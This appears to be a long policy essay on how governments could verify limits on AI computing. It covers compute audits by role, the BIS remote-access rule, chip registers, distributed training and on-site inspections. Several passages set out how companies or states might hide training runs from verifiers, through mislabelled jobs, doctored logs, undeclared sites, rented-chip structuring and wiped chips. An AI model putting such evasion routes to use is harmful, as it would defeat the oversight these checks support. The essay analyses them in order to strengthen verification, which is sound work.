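None of this evidence shows intent, meaning the use a person has in mind. One researcher may hope to design a vaccine and another a pathogen, but if they run the same program on the same data, the chips perform the same operations and no sensor could distinguish the two jobs. The intended use can also change after the job has finished. A company may train a model to find software flaws and repair them, and someone else may later use the same weights to exploit such flaws.

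Emails, project plans and interviews with staff are evidence of intent, but people can write or say misleading things. Rule-makers therefore tend to substitute something that leaves a record, such as who the customer is or what a job could lead to, whatever the reason for running it. The law can also disregard intent. According to an advisory on the legal site Mondaq, most US export controls and sanctions impose strict liability, so a company can break them without knowing or meaning to. Enforcement agencies then treat knowledge or intent as a reason for a heavier penalty. The advisory suggests that data-centre operators who only host other companies' chips should still know who uses them and for what.

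### An audit of compute by role

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) describes a four-step scheme a company could use to show outsiders what share of its computing goes into making AI more capable.

The company first logs every job in a database that accounts for all its chip-hours. Each entry lists the type of chip and the time window. An entry for a research job must also list the job's owner, code and datasets, and link to the AI agent that started it and any jobs or agents it started. An auditor can use these links to trace a training run back through a chain of agents. An entry for an inference job must list the model, the number of tokens, the account that requested the work, and whether the output feeds into training. The company also keeps the transcript unless the customer has a zero-data-retention agreement. An entry for a monitoring job, in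 which one model checks the work of others, must link to whatever the job monitors.

The company then adds up the chip-hours, converting them to a common unit such as H100-equivalents because chips differ in speed. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and the rest. A job counts as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Capabilities work includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that supports these. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define it precisely, but they think the exact boundary matters little, provided that a company can't gain much capability from internal compute that falls outside the definition. The company also estimates how much of its hardware sat idle, as spares, during downtime or in racks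 not yet in service.

Their example of the result looks like this:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers, with no later training on the output | 19% |
| Serving customers, with later training on the output | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The company learns from those conversations, so the 2% counts towards capabilities and brings that share to 66%. In a second example, a company that has agreed to pace itself has a capabilities share of 20% and uses 51% for serving customers. Nearly a third of the company's chips would move from research to serving customers.

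The third step is publication, perhaps every two weeks. The report would give the allocation, the method, the estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company had classed as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be picked. The sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project if a tenth of that compute were mislabelled, and a 45% chance if only a fiftieth were, though the chance would build up over successive reports. Someone would still have to recognise the project as mislabelled from the company's own description.

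Dean and Larsen want the company to publish through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires and move to financial filings or direct regulation as soon as possible. Executives could still lie, and staff could conspire without their leaders' knowledge, but Dean and Larsen expect legal liability to make chief executives and boards check their own figures much more carefully.

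An outside auditor then verifies the disclosure. The case for this step is strong. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury could directly verify only 21% of 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 AI developers, using the information released with them. Compute shares would be harder for outsiders to check than most claims because the logs are private. It is less clear whether enough qualified auditors exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) draws on industries with more mature assurance systems, and presents its eight principles for auditing AI companies as a deliberately ambitious long-term vision.

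Dean and Larsen say the basic version of their scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company under a limit has a great deal to gain from falsifying its allocation, which it has little reason to do when it only has to report it. They are particularly worried that a company could, without an outright lie, have capabilities work done on computers outside the company or classify it as something else. They recommend that each report state explicitly that the company is doing neither.

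With additional measures, they argue, auditors could hold the error to about 6% even under significant pressure to cheat. This estimate comes from their analysis of possible attacks, and no company has yet tested it. If it means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities might be using 26%, nearly a third more than it declared. An audit that accurate could easily distinguish a paced company from one using 66% for capabilities, but it could not enforce the difference between 20% and 22%, so a regulator would have to set the limit with a margin.

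### Limits that depend on the sorting

Dean and Larsen's audit measures how a company allocates its resources, but a government would still have to decide whether and when to change that allocation. Under IFP's proposal, the government would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds after careful analysis. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would shift its computing power and staff away from those activities. The resources could go into inference and new applications; its example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. They could also go into research that makes further automation safer, including work on society's resilience to AI. Progress under this system might still be much faster than today's.

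IFP's approach would interfere less with companies until its thresholds were crossed, but IFP would have to judge which improvements are dangerous, as well as whether a job improves capabilities. Dean and Larsen need only make the second judgement, and they can be strict about it because publishing a number does not stop anyone from doing research. IFP leaves open whether the trigger should be the speed of research or the kind of capability. The verification tools are also unfinished, and IFP recommends forming a consortium of government and industry to prototype them, providing test hardware that outsiders can use, and building a data centre designed to be fully verifiable.

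The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* avoids part of the sorting problem. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, which would leave 5% for improving capabilities. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could reliably separate safety research from capabilities research, because companies know far more than the regulator and most research mixes the two. It would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety allowance for capabilities research would then be paying for work that also benefited its competitors.

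Having to publish its experiments may also lead a company to keep its best models and code out of them, which would make the safety research less relevant to the systems that matter. The group would therefore begin with a minimum of about 5% and raise it if the arrangement worked. It also assumes that published safety work would advance capabilities by as much as another 5% of compute, so the effective allowance would be nearer 10%.

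These proposals limit the share of a company's compute that can go to internal research, so the amount allowed grows with the total. If a company's stock of chips grows fivefold, 20% of the new total equals everything it had before. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company can put into internal research. A cap would hold research compute constant as the company grew, but the auditor would have to measure the company's total capacity accurately, as well as how it is divided between uses. Under a share limit, an error in converting between chip types matters only if the company uses different chips for different purposes.

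### A rule that turns on the user

The US government has adopted a rule based on the end user. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of advanced chips. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them abroad. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), this helped make Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand some of the largest importers of AI chips. BIS (2026) announced that the new rule aims to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

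The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of countries at 22, including China, Russia and Iran.

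The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each value. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 750 of them. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would need just over a year to reach the European line of 10²⁵ operations, so the rule covers customers who are far from training a frontier model. Coverage depends on where the customer or its parent has its headquarters. The rule therefore applies to a Chinese retailer that rents 1,000 H100s to run a customer-service chatbot, but not to a French company that rents 10,000 to train a frontier model. BIS doesn't need to know whether a customer is military, and a company's headquarters are much easier to establish than what it will do with the chips.

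Customer records are therefore the main evidence. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including their direct and indirect owners. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before going ahead. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives a stricter reading, in which the exporter would then be presumed to know of a violation.

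The rule also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre begins to serve a restricted customer above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs permission, even though no hardware has moved. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

There is one exception based on how the customer uses the chips. The exporter needs no licence if the data centre provides computing only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The system has to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting, and one that generates new content doesn't qualify. Customer records can't establish any of this. An operator would have to see the customer's code or job logs to confirm exclusive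 design and use, or else trust the customer's word.

WilmerHale questions whether BIS had the authority to make the whole rule. The agency had previously advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which Congress has not passed. BIS also maintains that renting chips abroad to Chinese companies was already a violation under a 2023 rule, a position that surprised many in the industry. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

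A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows some chip sales to China under licence. It requires the buyer to screen its remote users and keeps the existing limits on military use.

### Four hard cases

In reinforcement learning, generating the model's attempts is technically inference, even though it is part of training. Imagine a job in which 10,000 chips generate attempts and 2,000 perform updates. A sensor that detects updates would identify only the 2,000 as training, and the other 10,000 would look like a busy chatbot service. A cap on training chips alone would therefore cover a sixth of the job. Dean and Larsen would count all 12,000 chips as capabilities work, because they put internal inference that supports training in the same category as the training. That classification fits the job's purpose, but an auditor can reach it only by using the logs.

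Experiments that serve both safety and capabilities are hard to classify even with perfect logs. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both less likely to do harm and a better product. Dean and Larsen's strict rule counts this work as capabilities research. The rule is easy to apply and removes the incentive to describe ordinary research as safety research. Under a 20% limit, however, useful safety work would compete with everything else for the same allowance, and companies might drop it. The AI Futures Project would accept such work as safety research if the company published it. A regulator could combine the two rules by counting mixed work as capabilities research unless the company publishes it.

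Customer conversations can become training data after the chips have finished generating them. A company might answer a question in March, log the work as customer service, and decide in May to train on the conversation. The March report would then have understated the share of computing that went to capabilities, and the company would need to correct it or count the chip-hours when it used the data. Dean and Larsen also count conversations that the company paraphrases before training on them, so the auditor has to follow the data through several steps. This is harder to check for customers with zero data retention, because the company keeps no transcript. The AI Futures Project would instead have companies agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. This would be simpler to audit, but companies would lose a source of information about how their products fail.

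The rules could treat the drug-discovery model from the start of this section very differently. IFP would encourage it as an applied use of AI, much like AlphaFold. The revoked US order might have made it reportable, because the order set a lower line for biological models. The outcome under Dean and Larsen's rule is less certain, because a narrow model of proteins probably wouldn't improve a company's chatbot, but the experiments behind it might produce training methods that would. If the company renting the chips has a Chinese parent, BIS's remote-access rule applies whatever the model is for. The evidence needed to check the job also differs: project records for IFP, training data for the revoked order, code and experiments for Dean and Larsen, and a register of company owners for BIS.

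### Whether the line between training and inference will last

Training updates a model's weights and inference doesn't, so the two will remain distinct kinds of computation. But the distinction is becoming a worse guide to which jobs make AI more capable. With reinforcement learning and synthetic data, much of the work of improving a model is already inference. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that what a deployed model can do depends heavily on its tools, such as web search or a coding environment. A developer can improve those tools without changing the weights.

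Automated research would take this further. When an AI agent designs an experiment or writes a faster training algorithm, it is running inference, even though the result is a better next model. IFP cites a forecast by METR that AI will automate over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. It is uncertain how much that would accelerate progress, and as of August 2026 Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up in capabilities. But if the forecast is even roughly right, a growing part of the research effort will be inference, which a verifier who can only detect training will miss.

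A total ban on training would also leave companies some ways to make progress. The AI Futures Project considers a temporary pause in which companies spend all their compute on outside customers. Companies might generate data beforehand to use after the pause, and their human engineers could keep making inference more efficient. The group still thinks the pause would work as a stopgap because it would stop frontier training. Another of its options is to let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. To enforce this, an auditor would have to examine what a model was doing and judge whether it counted as research. The type of arithmetic would be irrelevant.

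The distinction between inference for outside customers and inference for the company itself may be more durable. Both Dean and Larsen's categories and the AI Futures Project's 70% minimum depend on it. An outside request comes with an account, a payment and usually a transcript, but auditors would have to confirm that the customers were real and were not doing research on the company's behalf. The distinction would still fail for a system that updated its weights after every conversation, because each answer to a customer would also be a step in training the company's model.

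## Accounting for all the computing time at a site

An audit of a company's logs will miss any training run the company left out, even if every entry is accurate. The verifier also has to show that no large run went undeclared, by accounting for the computing time at each known site and looking for sites the company never mentioned.

### Four checks and six ways to make them

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals, adapted from how the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a state's nuclear declarations are correct and complete. Suppose an operator declares one training run at its main site. The verifier needs evidence that the operator trained that model with the declared code and data. It also has to check that the work was allowed, because an operator could truthfully declare a model trained on forbidden biological data and hope that nobody notices. Finally,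 it has to rule out a second large job at the same site and undeclared chips elsewhere.

A cheat needs to defeat only one of these checks and will pick the weakest, so the whole system is only as strong as that one. A cheat could also hide a little work at a declared site and a little at a secret one. Baker and colleagues suggest accounting for this, for example by halving the hidden work allowed under each check.

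Verifying some rules takes only part of this effort. To enforce a cap on the number of chips a state may own, a verifier only has to look for hidden chips. If a rule requires a company to serve customers the model it advertises, the verifier can ignore everything else the company does.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. In principle, each layer could support all four checks, so a failure in one would not make the whole system fail.

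| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign records of the code and data they run | Skilled attackers may defeat them, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The most complete version needs redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power meters and similar devices help estimate the total work, while trusted computers test the declarations | Estimates are imprecise |
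| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | The verifier questions staff | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | States spy on one another | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The layers of monitoring that rely on people could start earliest. Published credits for GPT-4 name 287 contributors and those for Google's Gemini name 1,254, so a large secret project would have many potential informants. That protection weakens if AI takes over more of the research.

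### The balance

Compute accounting is a way to rule out large hidden jobs at a known site. Its unit is the chip-hour, one chip available for one hour, and the verifier works out a balance:

unexplained chip-hours = available chip-hours − verified work − idle time

A site with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the verifier confirms 183.6 million chip-hours of declared work and 21.6 million of idle time, 10.8 million remain unexplained. That is 5% of the total, or 5,000 chips running for the full 90 days. If each chip peaks at 10¹⁵ operations per second and reaches 40% of that, the unexplained time is enough for about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. An operator could therefore account for 95% of its computing time and still secretly train a model above the European threshold.

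That figure is a maximum, because short gaps at different times on different chips are of little use for training. However, an operator who planned to cheat would schedule the gaps to coincide.

The permitted error has to shrink as sites grow. The table gives the largest share of computing time that could go unexplained while still keeping hidden work below each threshold, assuming the same chips and the same 90 days.

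| Chips at the site | 10²⁴ (MIRI's proposed cap) | 10²⁵ (European line) | 10²⁶ (American line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 32% | The whole site falls short |
| 100,000 | 0.32% | 3.2% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032% | 0.32% | 3.2% |

At Colossus 2, which has the capacity of 1.48 million H100s, the accounting would have to be accurate to within about 0.2% to rule out a hidden run at the European threshold. Errors also build up over time. If 5% of the computing time at the 100,000-chip site were unaccounted for, that would allow about 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations over a year, so a verifier who didn't carry unexplained time over from one quarter to the next could miss a slow training run.

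### Where the errors come from

After confirming how many operations a declared job needed, a verifier still has to convert them into chip-hours, which depends on how fast the chips ran. Baker and colleagues report that chips achieve from below 1% to around 90% of their peak speed, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software. The 16,000-chip run from the discussion of thresholds took about 35 million chip-hours at 40% of peak. If the verifier assumes 50%, it will account for only about 28 million, and an honest operator will have to explain the other 7 million. If the verifier assumes 40% but the chips actually reached 50%, the operator can secretly use 7 million chip-hours, enough for about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations at the higher speed.

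Baker and colleagues would lean towards assuming high efficiency, which makes it harder to hide work but causes more false alarms. To limit false alarms, they would use the best speed engineers achieve in practice, rather than a theoretical maximum, and offer operators technical help to reach it. Between rival states, this help would transfer technology from one to the other.

A verifier could instead estimate the total number of operations from the chips' electricity use and compare it with the declared total. The comparison would have to allow for repeated work, because chips often recalculate earlier results during the backward pass of training when fetching them from memory would take longer. If the verifier allows 1.3 operations for every one the model needs, an operator that declares 5 × 10²⁵ operations and repeats none could hide another 1.5 × 10²⁵. Banning repetition would remove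 this allowance but make training less efficient.

Electricity use also gives only an imprecise estimate of the number of operations, because a chip's efficiency depends on its temperature, clock speed and the kind of arithmetic it is doing. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. That variation alone is several times the margin in the table for checking a million-chip site against the European threshold.

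Idle time has to be checked too, since an operator could report busy chips as idle. Meters on the power supply to each server can show that the chips drew little electricity. Time spent running models for customers is harder to confirm when the company keeps no record of the conversations. Baker and colleagues suggest that customers with small amounts of data could vouch for their own use, with identity checks on a sample, but a small customer might not notice if it received a cheaper model than it paid for. Some AI chips also do other work, such as weather simulation. The operator could move that work to ordinary processors, or the verifier could develop a separate test for it.

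An unexplained remainder therefore does not prove cheating. Baker and colleagues would first ask for clarification, then investigate the site more closely, and demand that the operator switch off its chips only in extreme cases. They expect sensors and network taps to suit agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share of computing. This is probably in an agreement's early years, before better algorithms make that share more dangerous.

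### Looking for undeclared sites

The balance covers only chips that the verifier knows about. The hidden work in the example could also run on 5,000 chips in a separate building, and even a perfect account of the main site would not reveal it. The case for monitoring therefore depends on finding and counting chips wherever they are, which is the second of the four premises at the start.

Analysts can find the largest sites in satellite images. They look for very large flat-roofed buildings, substations, rows of backup generators and the round fans of cooling towers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Layouts vary by country, and operators in hot climates may put the substation indoors. The method works best for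 sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones can occupy ordinary buildings that show none of these features.

Researchers disagree about how useful satellite images are. In 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that analysts could hardly work out the number, type or power use of chips from them. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellites can't see chips indoors, but its study of a site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis found that companies' announcements did not always match the activity on the ground. Analysts can therefore use images to check what a company has announced about a known site, which is easier than finding a deliberately hidden one.

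*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers several other sources of evidence. Infrared images can show the heat from chips, grid data can reveal unexplained power use, and customs records can show a country importing more chips than its declared sites need. Banks could report large purchases of AI hardware. But an operator can hide the heat by releasing it into a large body of water and hide purchases by using shell companies. Chips made domestically don't pass through customs, and energy data may be too imprecise to reveal smaller violations.

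Combining sources of evidence helps, because hiding from one can expose the operator to another. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre, which would be invisible from above. Few companies know how to build one, so the owner would probably have to hire such a company, and its employees could report the project.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report, argue that a treaty should track chips rather than data centres. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, similar to the power used by 5,500 American homes and about an eighth of that used by the smallest sites that satellite analysts reliably cover. They estimate that around 500 data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW. Most data-centre power at the time went to non-AI work, so inspecting all of these sites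 would mean visiting many irrelevant buildings, including some that run classified government networks.

Power use will also become less informative. The number of operations chips perform per watt grows about 1.6 times each year, so a 6 MW site could do about four times as much work after three years. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, and a verifier who counted their output could compare the total with the chips found later. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor the construction of data centres. They think that may be enough for domestic rules, because companies are less likely to build secret sites under them.

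A chip register would list each chip's owner and location, and owners would report every sale, move and disposal. The verifier could then draw up a balance for the whole supply:

missing chips = chips made − chips on the register − chips destroyed

Baker and colleagues would check random samples of chips from the factory to the end of their working lives, and perhaps exempt people who own only a few. Inspectors would visit sites to count chips and compare the counts with the register. The register would need to cover many owners besides the best-known AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

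Chips bought before a register existed are the largest gap. Someone would have to trace them from old sales records, and some have already gone missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, in breach of US export controls. The middle estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the world's stock. Over 90 days, 660,000 H100s could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations, or 200 times the European threshold, although the smuggled chips belong to many buyers.

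The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling investigators miss. Epoch AI made one estimate from indictments and press reports about chips leaving legal channels, and another from the number of sellers in China and the size of their orders. The estimates had middle values of about 530,000 and 700,000, which are reasonably close for an illegal trade. In one of the largest cases, a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at the company's sites. A register would reveal such a gap, but not where the other 50,000 processors were. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

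Manufacturers could build location checks into new chips. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) says that most existing chips have no such feature and that manufacturers can add it only to chips that already have suitable firmware. The rest will therefore lack location checks for as long as they remain useful. To reduce the number of chips that can't be located this way, Scher and Thiergart propose tracking resales now and offering universities and small companies incentives to move their chips into large data centres.

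### One training run over many sites

Small groups of hidden chips used to be less worrying, because it was fair to assume that each group could train only a small model. To train a large one together by ordinary methods, the groups would have to pool their results at every step. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, explains that without careful design this exchange can take longer than the calculations. With a typical home connection, training a model of 671 billion weights this way would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

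Distributed training gets around the problem by having the groups communicate less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups average their changes. Researchers found that 500 steps between exchanges cut the traffic 500-fold with only a small loss of quality. The groups can also compress what they send. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes compute, and the waste grows with the number of groups. Going from one group to eight has about the same effect as cutting training compute by a third. Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google extended the method in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), so that a run can continue when some chips fail and can combine different kinds of chip. A cheat could therefore add old, unregistered chips to registered ones.

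According to Rahman, the largest published run of this kind by May 2026 was Covenant-72B, a model with about 72 billion weights. It took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about half of MIRI's proposed cap and a twentieth of the European line, and matched the quality of Meta's similarly sized Llama 2 model from 2023. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the leading models, but that the scale of such projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. Another year at that pace would bring them to about the European line.

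Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that these projects will catch up with the largest training runs this decade. It expects the methods to work at that scale, but the small companies and volunteers who use them would struggle to gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at its peak speed.

A state or large company that already owned the chips would not have this problem. Rahman simulated a wealthy developer that uses many sites, each below the size that MIRI would monitor, and found that together they could exceed every compute threshold in existing or proposed rules. This would cost far more than using one large cluster, and costs rose steeply with scale. The models would also be weaker than their compute totals suggest, since a simulated run of 10²⁶ operations was only about as good as a conventional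 run a fifth of that size. Rahman extrapolated from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to as many as 250 times that number. The evidence that distributed runs can cross the lower thresholds is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the estimates at the American threshold.

Cheats could also spread a run across rented chips. Ansari calls this compute structuring, by analogy with splitting a bank deposit to keep each part below the reporting limit. A RAND model that Ansari cites splits a run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations into 58 jobs of 10²² each. No single cloud provider would see anything reportable, so detecting the run would require providers to share records or a regulator to combine them. Ansari considers distributed training the strongest sceptical argument in the field, because it might make large training runs physically undetectable within a decade.

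Monitoring internet traffic probably won't solve this. The groups exchange so little data that their encrypted traffic can pass for ordinary use, and Rahman rates the effectiveness of such monitoring as very low against both companies and states. He rates a chip register with location checks as high against companies and medium against states. Rahman would also add a memory limit to the definition of a small cluster. MIRI's proposal counts only speed, so it leaves out clusters with modest speed but enough memory to hold a large model. With a memory limit as well, a developer evading the rule would need about five times as many sites for the same quality, and a hidden run at the European threshold would cost about half as much again.

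More sites also need more people to set up and maintain them, any of whom might report the project. The US Senate has passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, and Rahman proposes a similar scheme for unauthorised training. Such a scheme would work much less well inside a foreign state's own program. There, inspectors might do better by searching a suspected site at short notice, since evidence from one site could lead them to the rest. They would have to search the suspected sites at the same time, because newer training methods can continue after losing a few sites.

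## Inspectors on site

In an on-site inspection, people working for the verifier enter a building and compare what they find with what the operator has declared. One form is a short-notice search of a suspected site. Inspectors check records against physical objects, so they may find a room of servers that no record mentions. A paper audit compares a company's records with one another, so false records will pass if they agree. A model evaluation tests what a finished model does, usually over a network connection, and the tester doesn't need to know which chips the model runs on.

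Wasil and colleagues describe scheduled periodic visits, continuous monitoring by inspectors who stay at the site, and challenge inspections, which another party can demand at short notice when it suspects a violation. The idea of challenge inspections comes from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. On routine visits to chemical plants, its inspectors tour the site, draw up a plan, examine the equipment and then review the records. They spend longer at plants that handle more dangerous chemicals, and an AI treaty could similarly require longer inspections of the largest clusters.

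### The steps of a visit

Suppose an operator has declared a site with 100,000 H100s and inspectors arrive to check. They would start with the floor plan and the power supply. At the ratio given earlier, about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, the site should need about 120 MW. If its transformers can deliver 180 MW, they could power another 50,000 chips, and the inspectors would walk through every hall on the plan looking for them. The surplus may be innocent, since operators often install power before the chips arrive, but then the inspectors should find empty halls.

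Inspectors would next count the chips. H100s usually sit in groups of eight under heat sinks inside a closed server, so inspectors can count servers from the aisle but have to open one to see its chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving every AI chip a unique identifier, which inspectors would compare with the declared list. They would also check that the site uses only approved chip models, that the chips' combined speed is within any limit, and that nobody has tampered with them. Reading the identifiers through the servers' software would be much quicker than opening the servers, but the operator controls that software.

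Inspectors can tell from the cabling how many of the chips could work together. Training a large model needs fast links among thousands of chips, while a chatbot can run on small groups. Scher and Thiergart would use this difference to restrict sites that are supposed to do only inference. In their example, chips are in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything outside it. The slow links can carry users' text but not the gradients of a large training run. Inspectors could confirm this layout without seeing any code, which is easier than establishing what the site has run. Low-communication training methods such as DiLoCo weaken the test, so the verifier would have to account for them when setting the bandwidth limit.

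An operator could rewire the site the day after the team leaves, so the inspectors would leave some equipment behind. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts seals on nuclear material that have unique identifiers and show clear damage if opened. Similar seals could go on server cabinets and cable ducts. Scher and Thiergart would add security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay in the building. The team could also fit meters that record power use between visits. Ansari argues that hardware for governing AI, like the IAEA's seals, should reveal interference but need not withstand it.

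The team then draws a random sample of chips or records to examine closely. The verifier has to choose the sample, for example by picking identifiers from a chip register, because an operator with something to hide would offer chips or records that don't reveal it. Before leaving, the inspectors interview staff.

Even a thorough inspection can't establish what a site's chips were doing last month. An H100 looks the same after a forbidden training run as it does after a month of processing customer queries. Its memory holds only the current job's data, which the next job overwrites. The operator may keep logs, but Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs and hidden hardware as ways to beat an inspection. Inspectors can therefore confirm a site's capacity but need another source for its past use, such as records that the chips store and sign.

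Inspectors can find some of the missing information in other buildings. At a developer's offices, they could read code, check whether the company ran the safety tests it promised and ask staff about their concerns. Wasil and colleagues note that a developer could respond by moving forbidden work to an organisation that hasn't registered as an AI developer. At a chip factory, the floor area and the number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, limit how many chips it can make. Inspectors could also take partly finished chips to check that they contain any security features a treaty requires.

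### How many chips to examine

Assume that the chips do keep some evidence of their work. If a share *f* of them took part in a violation and inspectors examine *n* chips at random, then

chance of missing the violation = (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips (1%) took part in a violation, inspectors who check 300 chips at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This is because the chance that all 300 are clean is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. If only 100 chips (0.1%) took part, inspectors need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. The sample needed for 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the share of chips involved.

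The required sample hardly depends on the size of the site if the share of chips in the hidden run stays the same, so 300 chips would also be enough at a million-chip site where 1% took part. However, a hidden run that needs a fixed number of chips is harder to find at a larger site, because those chips are a smaller share of the total. The table shows the sample needed for a 95% chance of catching a hidden run that takes 90 days, if each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, as in the earlier examples.

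| Chips at the site | Run of 10²⁴ operations | Run of 10²⁵ | Run of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 92 | 8 | The whole site falls short |
| 100,000 | 930 | 92 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,300 | 930 | 92 |

These samples are small because large runs need so many chips. A run at the American threshold would occupy about 32,000 chips, nearly a third of the middle site, for the 90 days. A developer trying to avoid detection could use half as many chips for twice as long, which would double the sample needed but also give inspectors twice as long to visit.

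The required sample doubles if only half the chips involved still hold evidence, and if the operator has wiped all of them, examining every chip at the site would find nothing. Faults can also make legitimately used chips look suspicious. If one in a thousand of these chips sets off a false alarm, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of producing at least one, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance. Without a slower second test for chips that fail the first, inspectors would accuse honest operators on most large visits.

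### A cheat who has to stay hidden

Inspectors don't have to be nearly certain of catching a violation in order to prevent it. Cryptographers use the term "covert adversary" for a party that will cheat only if it is unlikely to get caught, much like the operator Shavit had in mind. Cheating is a bad bet for such a party if

chance of detection × penalty > gain

Suppose a secret training run would be worth $1 billion to a company, and exposure would cost it $5 billion in fines and lost business. A detection chance above 20% would then be enough to deter it. If 1% of the chips took part, inspectors could reach 20% by examining 23 chips, instead of the 300 needed for a 95% chance. Quarterly visits that each had a 10% chance of finding the violation would have a 57% chance of finding it within two years, provided that the evidence lasts and each visit draws a fresh sample.

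When a state breaks an agreement, the penalty is often that other states stop cooperating with it. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, explain that a state has more reason to comply if it expects many future dealings with the others, and if they will notice cheating quickly and respond. The others also need to know who cheated. Harack and colleagues think the need to identify the culprit is one reason why cyberattacks are common and wars between states are rare. Undeclared servers in a declared data centre would implicate its operator, but a training run spread over rented chips might be hard to trace to anyone.

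Deterrence fails when the gain from cheating outweighs any penalty. A government that expected a secret model to give it lasting military superiority might accept a high risk of discovery, and might not mind being discovered after training had finished, because it would already have the weights.

### What nuclear inspections can teach

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb. It tries to detect the loss of that much before a state could turn it into a weapon. It aims to do this within about one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. Harack and colleagues note that the time a state needs to build a weapon affects how often other states will insist on checks.

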